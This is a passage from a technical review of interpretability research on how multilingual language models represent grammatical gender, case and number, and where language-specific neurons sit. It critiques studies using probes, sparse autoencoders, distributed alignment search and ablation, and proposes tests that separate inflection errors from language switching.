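The paper identifies the measure as Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 1 even in bits, so the values must be on another scale and only their ratios are informative. For determiners, adding one fixed vector removes about 86 per cent of the difference, so this direction affects the choice between forms such as *el* and *la*. However, Amini and colleagues intervened on the state from which the model computes its prediction and did not ablate any component, so the experiment does not show which heads or neurons add gender information to that state.

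Amini and colleagues' results provide little evidence about grammatical gender in inanimate nouns. Their program cannot change the gender of a noun like *puente* ("bridge"), which has only a masculine form, without replacing the word, so they used only animate nouns, whose gender is also part of their meaning. Some of the effects they measured are not grammatical. XLM-R gives *racional* ("rational") a higher probability with masculine nouns and *hermoso* or *hermosa* ("beautiful") a higher one with feminine nouns. Agreement cannot explain this, because *racional* has the same form in both genders and the researchers added together the probabilities of *hermoso* and *hermosa*.

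The altered sentences also reveal a weakness of probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from a model's states. Probes that predicted the noun's gender from a vector for the whole sentence were more than 90 per cent accurate on the original sentences, but only about 60 per cent when the test included altered ones. The probes evidently relied on other properties of the sentence that tend to go with gender.

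### Units and features that languages share

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether models encode grammatical categories in the same places across 43 languages. Like Mueller and colleagues, they use "neurons" to mean entries in the model's state vector, in this case after the last layer. For each language and category, they selected the 50 entries most informative about the category's value, such as masculine, feminine or neuter for Russian gender. They trained and tested each probe on different vocabulary so it could not succeed by memorising words.

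In multilingual BERT, the state has 768 entries, so two random sets of 50 would share about 7 per cent of their entries on average. The average overlap between languages, across all categories and models, was about 20 per cent. The table gives the share of language pairs with a statistically significant overlap:

| Category | Pairs compared | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
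| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Animacy | 28 | 14% | 57% | 32% |

The overlap is significant far more often for number than for gender or case. The fact that English marks number does not fully explain this, because English also marks tense, and the overlap for tense is significant less often than for gender in all three models. Stańczak and colleagues found that overlap generally falls as a category has more possible values, and some languages have many cases. The figures for animacy, a grammatical distinction between living and non-living things, come from only eight languages, almost all of them Slavic.

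Languages in the same branch of a family tended to share more entries. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) cites other work in which similar gender categories mattered more than ancestry. Its own experiments cannot separate the two factors because they cover only Spanish and French, which are closely related and both have masculine and feminine genders.

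Stańczak and colleagues did not test the effect of removing these entries, but *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* includes an ablation. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B, and trained a probe for each grammatical category in each of up to 23 languages. They selected the 32 autoencoder features that most affected each probe. For the same category, two languages shared up to half of these features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

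In Llama, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent. The probes therefore depend mainly on a small set of features that many languages share.

The ablation measures the accuracy of the probes, so it does not show that the model itself would make gender mistakes without these features. The averages also cover all the categories, not gender alone. The researchers noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the text the model wrote. Each probe's input is the sum of the states of all the tokens in a text, which resembles the whole-sentence vectors that gave misleading probe results in the Spanish experiment.

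Some of the features are not specific to gender either. Masculine gender and singular number share 40.6 per cent of their features, compared with an average of 13.9 per cent for two different categories. The paper attributes this overlap to words that express both at once, such as French *il* ("he").

The autoencoders learned their features mostly from English text, which provides little training signal for noun classes. Feature 22860 might therefore represent something that English also has, such as whether a person is male or female. Comparing its activation on *table* and *livre* ("book") would help test this.

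The paper's test of a gender feature in translation does not resolve the question, because it uses people's names. "When Sam was at the park" and "When Sarah was at the park" should continue with *he* and *she* in English, and their translations with *il* and *elle* in French and *er* and *sie* in German. Changing one feature often changed the gender of the translation, but this is evidence about pronouns rather than the grammatical gender of nouns such as *table*.

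### Swapping a single direction

In August 2026, Boguraev and colleagues compared 15 languages using distributed alignment search, a method for finding a direction that controls a particular prediction. They preferred it to sparse autoencoders partly because autoencoders can learn different features in each training run.

The method starts from a minimal pair, such as "James lied because" and "Mary lied because", which should continue with *he* and *she*. Let $b$ be the model's state at some layer and position in the first sentence, and $s$ the state at the same place in the second. Ordinary activation patching would replace all of $b$ with $s$. Distributed alignment search replaces only the part of $b$ that lies along a direction $a$, a vector of length 1:

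$$b' = b + \left(s \cdot a - b \cdot a\right)a$$

Suppose a state has only two entries, with $b = (3, 1)$ for the first sentence, $s = (1, -2)$ for the second, and $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The value along $a$ is 2.6 for $b$ and −1.0 for $s$. The swap changes $b$ to $(0.84, -1.88)$, whose value along $a$ is also −1.0. The part of $b$ perpendicular to $a$ stays the same.

The researchers used gradient descent to find a direction for which the swap makes the model predict *she* instead of *he*, training for 100 steps with four examples per step. They learned a separate direction for each layer and each position in the sentence, then tested each one on 100 new pairs in the same language and on the corresponding sentences in other languages.

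They studied four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters (mGPT, Tiny Aya and two Llama 3.2 models) and three constructions:

| Construction | Languages | English pair | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb number agreement | 12 | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | James / Mary lied because | he / she |
| Missing object | 7 | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop |

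In the last construction, *what* already supplies the object of *saw*, so the sentence can end there.

A trained direction might change predictions for reasons unrelated to grammar, so the researchers used controls. In one, they kept the sentences but replaced the answers with unrelated words, such as *dog* and *give*. In another, they applied the direction for one construction to a different construction. Transfer between languages significantly exceeded both controls for every construction and model. This is good evidence that several languages share part of the signal for each construction.

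The evidence is slightly weaker for gender than for number, because a gender direction could merely link *he* and *she* with their translations. The researchers tested the equivalent possibility for number by replacing *is* and *are* with *has* and *have*, and the directions still transferred. They could not do this for gender because they had no suitable alternative to *he* and *she* across the languages.

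Transfer weakens with typological distance, which measures how much two languages differ in syntax. For each standard deviation increase in distance, the transfer score dropped by 0.32 to 0.50 for gender, by 0.43 to 0.58 for number and by 0.54 to 1.04 for missing objects, depending on the position in the sentence. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and related words, so these drops cannot be attributed to grammar alone. Some transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts, so it does not require shared tokens.

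Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data matters little for transfer between languages, but they tested this only in mGPT, and the result is less clear for gender than for the other constructions. For gender, a language's participation in transfer correlated at 0.72 with its amount of training data and at 0.85 with its average similarity to the other languages. With at most 13 languages, there is too little data to establish which factor matters more.

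The gender task includes Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have written pronouns for "he" and "she" but do not give nouns a grammatical gender. It therefore tests how models use a person's gender, not how they store each noun's grammatical gender.

Russian comes closer to grammatical gender because its past-tense verbs agree with their subjects in gender. "Ivan went" is Иван ходил, and "Maria went" is Мария ходила, whereas English *lied* is the same for James and Mary. A direction could therefore respond to the ending *-а* at the Russian verb instead of to information carried over from the name. The experiment also does not test whether the model chooses the right verb form, because the verb is only part of the context for predicting *он* ("he") or *она* ("she").

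The same Russian rule applies to objects, which allows a better test. "The magazine lay" is журнал лежал, and "the book lay" is книга лежала. If swapping the direction learned from James and Mary changed the predicted verb after книга from лежала to лежал, the model would be using the same signal for people's gender and for noun class. If the verb stayed the same but the pronouns changed, the two kinds of gender would be at least partly separate in the model.

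### Gender and case in German articles

Drechsel and colleagues study grammatical gender more directly, including nouns for objects, but German articles also depend on case, which marks a noun's role in the sentence. These are the singular forms of "the":

| Gender | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
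| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

In German, the nominative marks the subject, the accusative usually the direct object, the dative often the indirect object and the genitive often possession. The definite article has only six forms for the 12 singular combinations of case and gender, so *der* can be masculine or feminine.

Drechsel and colleagues examined four German models and two multilingual ones. They hid articles in Wikipedia sentences and calculated how a model's weights would have to change for it to prefer a different article, such as *die* instead of *der*. A small network compressed this change into one number, close to 1 for one direction of the swap and close to −1 for the reverse. It then turned the number back into an update they could add to the model's weights.

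Drechsel and colleagues trained each update to change the article for two combinations of gender and case and leave the other ten alone, but the updates often affected the others too. Many of the most affected weights were also the same for different swaps. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations to choose articles, rather than strictly on rules for gender and case.

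Side effects could distinguish these explanations. For example, suppose an update changes *der* to *die* for masculine subjects. If the update makes the model treat the noun as feminine, it should also change the masculine dative from *dem* to *der*. If it only makes *die* more likely than *der*, it should wrongly change the feminine dative from *der* to *die*.

One result favours the latter explanation. In models that read the words on both sides, the small network often gave the same number to any swap between *der* and *die*, whether the swap changed gender or case. The last step in choosing an article may therefore depend on particular word forms. Earlier layers could still represent gender and case separately, because changing weights near the output could cause the same side effects.

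### Case, classifiers and honorifics

For other kinds of case marking, the evidence is mostly correlational. English marks case only in pronouns such as *he* and *him*, and Finnish has many more cases than German. Stańczak and colleagues found that the neurons for case overlapped significantly in only 10 to 18 per cent of language pairs. The study with sparse autoencoders also identified features for accusative case, but its translation experiments covered only tense, gender and number.

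Chinese classifiers resemble grammatical gender because the noun determines the form of another word. "One book" is 一本书, with the classifier 本, while "one table" is 一张桌子, with 张. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the overlap between Chinese and English for classifiers and pronouns combined, so their result does not show how a model chooses between 本 and 张.

Honorifics, which express respect or social distance, appear in the work by Boguraev and colleagues only as clues to gender. In the Japanese sentences, *-kun* follows a boy's name and *-chan* a girl's, and the model has to predict "he" or "she". An experiment on honorifics themselves would have to vary the level of politeness while keeping the person's gender constant.

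A language can also have more values than English in a category they share. Arabic, for example, has a dual for exactly two things, as well as a singular and a plural. Boguraev and colleagues note that the dual might disrupt the transfer of a number direction from English to Arabic. Their method could detect weaker transfer, but it would not show how the model handles the dual.

None of these studies traces a complete circuit for a category that English lacks. For number agreement, Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified both a head that carries the subject's number and a neuron that promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. The gender studies provide no equivalent for French or Spanish, and *GKnow*, which uses circuit analysis and neuron ablation, examines gender in English. The evidence supports only the conclusion that models represent gender in ways that affect their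 choice of words, and that languages share part of this representation. The evidence of sharing is clearest for the gender of people.

Researchers could use the French sentences about the tree and the grass to look for the missing components. They could copy each head's output from "l'herbe est" into "l'arbre est" and see which heads make *verte* more likely relative to *vert*. They could then ablate those heads. If the model no longer chose the right adjective form for *herbe* but still chose *elle* for Marie, the heads would be good candidates for a component that handles grammatical gender but not the gender of people.

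## Where language-specific parts sit and whether they carry grammar

If the neurons that respond to French text also handled French gender and verb endings, searches for language-specific neurons would already have found many of the components for grammar that English lacks. One way to look for a connection is to compare where the two kinds of component sit in a model.

### Depth in the model

In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and more than 1,000 in each of the last four. They also measured how similar the model's states are for translations of the same text. The similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks and then declines, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. They conclude that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the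 late layers choose words in the right language. This is the usual explanation, but the evidence for it is the opposite trends in these two measurements, not a test of what the neurons do.

Their counts for individual languages look less like a U. The table gives the share of each language's neurons in four parts of the model:

| Language | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–47 | Layers 48–76 | Layers 77–80 |
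|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 21% | 17% | 33% | 29% |
| Japanese | 26% | 18% | 31% | 24% |
| Vietnamese | 32% | 14% | 39% | 14% |
| French | 18% | 13% | 53% | 16% |
| Spanish | 19% | 10% | 54% | 16% |
| Indonesian | 15% | 13% | 57% | 15% |

The neurons are densest at the two ends of the model, but more than half of those for French, Spanish and Indonesian lie in the broad band before the last four layers. Verb endings are unlikely to explain why so many neurons lie in this band, because Indonesian has the largest share there and its verbs do not change for tense or person.

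Some models also lack the early peak. In the 30-layer BLOOM model that Tang and colleagues tested, the first 20 layers contain about 1 per cent of the language-specific neurons, and the last five contain 89 per cent.

### Language information in every layer

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, October 2026) disputes the idea that middle layers are neutral between languages. Martins and Dunn ran 400,000 European Parliament sentences, in Portuguese, Spanish and French versions, through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. In each layer, they averaged the states of a sentence's tokens and measured how far the result was from each language's average. If a layer represented only content, a sentence and its translations should be about equally far from each language's average. Instead, 98 to 99 per cent of sentences were closest to their own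 language's average in layers 1, 8 and 16.

They also trained a classifier on each layer to distinguish about 200 languages, with 5,000 sentences per language. The F1 score, averaged over languages, was 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every other layer.

A further experiment used 70 short texts that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Martins and Dunn conclude that the model leans towards Spanish. But the distances they measured to each language's average are unreliable in the final layer, where 97 per cent of the clearly Portuguese comparison texts were closest to the French average. This may be partly because the averages came from parliamentary debates and the texts came from news sites.

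The results for parallel sentences and the classifier are more convincing, but they do not contradict the neuron counts as directly as the paper claims. LAPE counts the neurons in each layer that respond selectively to a language, whereas the classifier reads everything that has accumulated in the residual stream up to that layer. The stream keeps what earlier layers have added until some component cancels it. If the token embeddings and first layers add a signal for Thai, a classifier can still read it in layer 8, even if no neuron in that layer responds to Thai.

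The classifier can also use traces of the written form. It scored 0.99 to 1.00 for Thai, the only language in the data with its script, but 0.74 to 0.77 for Hindi, which it confused with other languages written in Devanagari. Information about the language is evidently present throughout this model, but this does not show that every layer has components devoted to a language, or that any of the information concerns grammar.

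### What researchers can read and what they can remove

A property can be easy to read from a model's states without having neurons of its own. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, demonstrated this in August 2026 with academic subjects. They compared four groups of subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, with four other domains: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron $n$ and domain $d$, they averaged the absolute value of the activation, $M_{d,n}$, and computed the domain's share:

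$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

A classifier identified which of four subjects a question belonged to from the model's states with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in three models had a share above 0.60 for any subject, where a neuron with no preference would have a share of 0.25 for each. Removing the neurons with the strongest preference for a subject did not selectively harm performance on that subject.

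Languages and code gave the opposite result. The researchers zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares for each domain and measured the rise in loss, in nats per token, beyond the rise from zeroing random neurons:

| Model | Neurons with a share above 0.60 | Rise in the same domain | Rise in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.060 |
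| Mistral 7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.006 |

The damage is highly selective. The largest effect was in Mistral, where zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and on English by only 0.013. But the four sets together make up about 8 per cent of each model, so most of the zeroed neurons must fall short of the 0.60 threshold. A rise of 8.58 nats also means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 5,000, and with damage on that scale, the loss cannot show whether the neurons had any particular role in grammar.

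The Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers of all three models, while those for English and code are spread fairly evenly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the early peak is missing because their models had been trained to follow instructions, unlike the Llama 2 models in the earlier work. BLOOM is strong evidence against this, since it had no instruction training and also lacks the early peak. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) applied LAPE to four models and found an early peak only in Llama 2. One of the models without the peak was Llama 3.1 8B, which also had no instruction training.

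Because they used the same method on each model, the models themselves must account for part of the disagreement about depth. The detection method could account for more of it in several ways:

- LAPE applies one entropy cut-off and one firing-rate threshold to the whole model. If neurons in the middle layers generally fire less often, few of them will qualify, however selective they are.
- Armstrong and colleagues use absolute values, so a neuron at +1 on Spanish and −1 on English shows no preference. LAPE can select such a neuron because it fires on only one of the two.
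- The choice of languages decides what counts as specific. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* assigns most Chinese neurons to groups of languages, especially Chinese with Japanese. A search for neurons that serve a single language would miss these if it included Japanese, whereas a comparison without Japanese would count them as Chinese.

Sparse autoencoders give a different result again. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applies a version of LAPE to autoencoder features and finds the language-specific ones mostly in the middle to late layers. Comparing all these methods on the same model, languages and texts would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

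### Autoencoder features tied to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same sentences, translated into ten languages, through each model so that the subject matter stayed constant. A feature's score for a language is its average activation on that language minus its average on the other nine. For most languages, one feature per layer scored far above the rest. In layer 10 of the smaller Gemma model, for example, feature 13788 is highly active on Chinese and barely active on other languages.

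These features respond to the preceding text as well as to individual words. The researchers had GPT-4o generate sentences that end in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more, and its own language's feature less, than it did alone. The effects were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and stronger in deeper layers. A Korean noun has no Spanish ending, so the Spanish feature seems more likely to signal that the text is in Spanish than to handle Spanish inflection.

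To test the features' effect, Deng and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that lies along a feature's direction. If $\hat d$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the state $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Removing a language's top two features from one layer raised the loss much more on that language than on the others, but the size of the effect varied greatly between layers. In some layers, removing the two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. The loss on Spanish also rose in several layers, because the second French feature was among the top two for Spanish in six of them.

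The features also help control the output language. Pushing the model towards another language only at tokens where the original language's features were active usually switched the output more reliably, and harmed other languages less, than pushing at every token. The researchers did not score grammar, so the rise in loss on French does not show whether the model got worse at French endings.

### A language's neurons and its subject matter

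Texts in different languages also tend to be about different things, and Namazifard and Galke's work shows how much this may matter. They applied LAPE to Wikipedia in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and then to a second collection that includes proverbs, survey answers about values, poetry and social norms. They called the neurons selected using the second collection "culture-specific". On average, 56.7 per cent of a culture's neurons were not among those for the associated language, and the rest were in both sets.

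In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing only the culture neurons outside the overlap raised perplexity on the cultural texts about 76 per cent as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. The researchers conclude that much cultural knowledge is separable from language.

The design does not support that conclusion well, because it pairs each culture with one language. For example, a neuron could distinguish the German item "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life") from the Persian texts by language alone. The second selection therefore nearly repeats LAPE on different texts. In that case, the 56.7 per cent shows how strongly a language's list of neurons depends on the kind of text. Comparing two separate samples of Wikipedia would give a baseline for this figure, and English texts about Danish customs would help separate culture from language.

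A neuron that LAPE calls Danish might respond to Danish place names or to the style of an encyclopaedia. Armstrong and colleagues also took their text from different sources, using Wikipedia for English and a collection of translations for Spanish and Chinese. One of their results suggests that such neurons can affect tasks unrelated to their assigned language. Zeroing Llama's Chinese neurons lowered its accuracy on English mathematics problems to 19.3 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent after zeroing random neurons.

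They attribute this to the amount of Chinese mathematics in the training data. If that were the cause, Qwen, which a Chinese company developed, should have lost the most, but it lost only 1.3 points. The test has 150 problems, so Llama's 10-point difference amounts to 15 answers, some of which could be due to chance.

### Shared location and shared function

The final layers contain many language-specific neurons, and ablation in Qwen2 shows that the late feed-forward layers are also necessary for putting English verbs into the past tense. But the inflection could depend on different neurons in those layers. In the largest Llama 2, language-specific neurons make up less than 6 per cent of the last four layers, and only 4 per cent of the assignments to a language in those layers are to English.

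Grammar also depends on early layers. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* divides Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four layers and disturbs 1 per cent of the neurons in one group at a time. Disturbing the early groups affected results on English grammar tests much more than disturbing the later ones. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the models in which LAPE finds language-specific neurons mainly in the upper layers, so these neurons are partly in different places from the ones that matter for grammar. In these tests the model has to pick the better of two sentences, and it may need the early layers to work out how the words relate to each other. It could still choose the final form of a verb in the late layers.

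*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looks for neurons that respond to phrase and sentence structure in Chinese, English or both. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and the multilingual model GLM-4, the neurons that respond in only one language are concentrated towards the final layers. In the first version of Gemma, they also appear in the initial layers. This method gets closer to grammar than comparing firing rates does, but it does not test inflection, and the finding does not show whether LAPE would select the same neurons.

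No published study seems to have measured how far neurons selected by language identity overlap with neurons selected for inflection. Existing lists are hard to combine because they contain different kinds of units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' agreement units are entries in the residual stream, whereas LAPE selects hidden units of the feed-forward network. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* compares removing its "grammar neurons" with removing five random sets, but it scores English sentences and does not compare its neurons with language-identity neurons.

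### Measuring the overlap

To compare the language set with the grammar set directly, researchers would have to select both from the same units of the same model. For Spanish, the language set could come from LAPE or the distribution-aware method, and the grammar set from pairs such as *yo hablo* and *yo habla*, where only the first is correct. Researchers could select neurons with half of the pairs and keep the other half for testing, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did for English.

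The overlap then needs a baseline that takes depth into account. Let $L_l$ and $G_l$ be the numbers of language and grammar neurons in layer $l$, and $N_l$ the total number of neurons there. If the two sets were unrelated apart from their depth, the expected overlap would be

$$E = \sum_l \frac{L_l\,G_l}{N_l}$$

Suppose each set has 200 neurons, all in the same layer of 10,000. Chance would give an overlap of four on average. If the researchers ignored layers and treated the neurons as random draws from all 300,000 in the model, they would expect an overlap of only 0.13, and four would look like strong evidence of a shared function.

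Even an overlap well above the baseline would not show what the neurons do, so the next step is to ablate them. The researchers would remove the neurons found only in the language set, those found only in the grammar set, and those in both, and compare each with random neurons from the same layers. After a Spanish context that ends in *yo*, they would record the probabilities of *hablo*, the wrong form *habla* and the English *speak*. Two scores separate the failures:

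$$\text{inflection error} = \frac{P(\textit{habla})}{P(\textit{hablo}) + P(\textit{habla})}$$

$$\text{switching} = \frac{P(\textit{speak})}{P(\textit{hablo}) + P(\textit{habla}) + P(\textit{speak})}$$

Invented probabilities show how the scores behave:

| Condition | *hablo* | *habla* | *speak* | Inflection error | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5% | 2% |
| Removed neurons only signal Spanish | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 5% | 74% |
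| Removed neurons only choose the ending | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 50% | 2% |

Both ablations raise the loss because they make the correct word less likely, so only the separate scores show which ability the model has lost. These scores also work when the model has switched to English, whereas counting errors in its free text doesn't, because there are no Spanish verbs to check.

If removing the language-only neurons made the model switch languages more often but left the inflection error near 5 per cent, those neurons would not be needed for choosing between these two endings. If it raised the inflection error much more than removing random neurons did, some neurons selected for a language's identity would also contribute to its grammar, even though the search for grammar neurons did not find them. The same test could be applied to Deng and colleagues' features. Removing the French ones and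 comparing *vert* with *verte* after "l'herbe est" would show whether they affect gender agreement or mainly keep the model writing in French.
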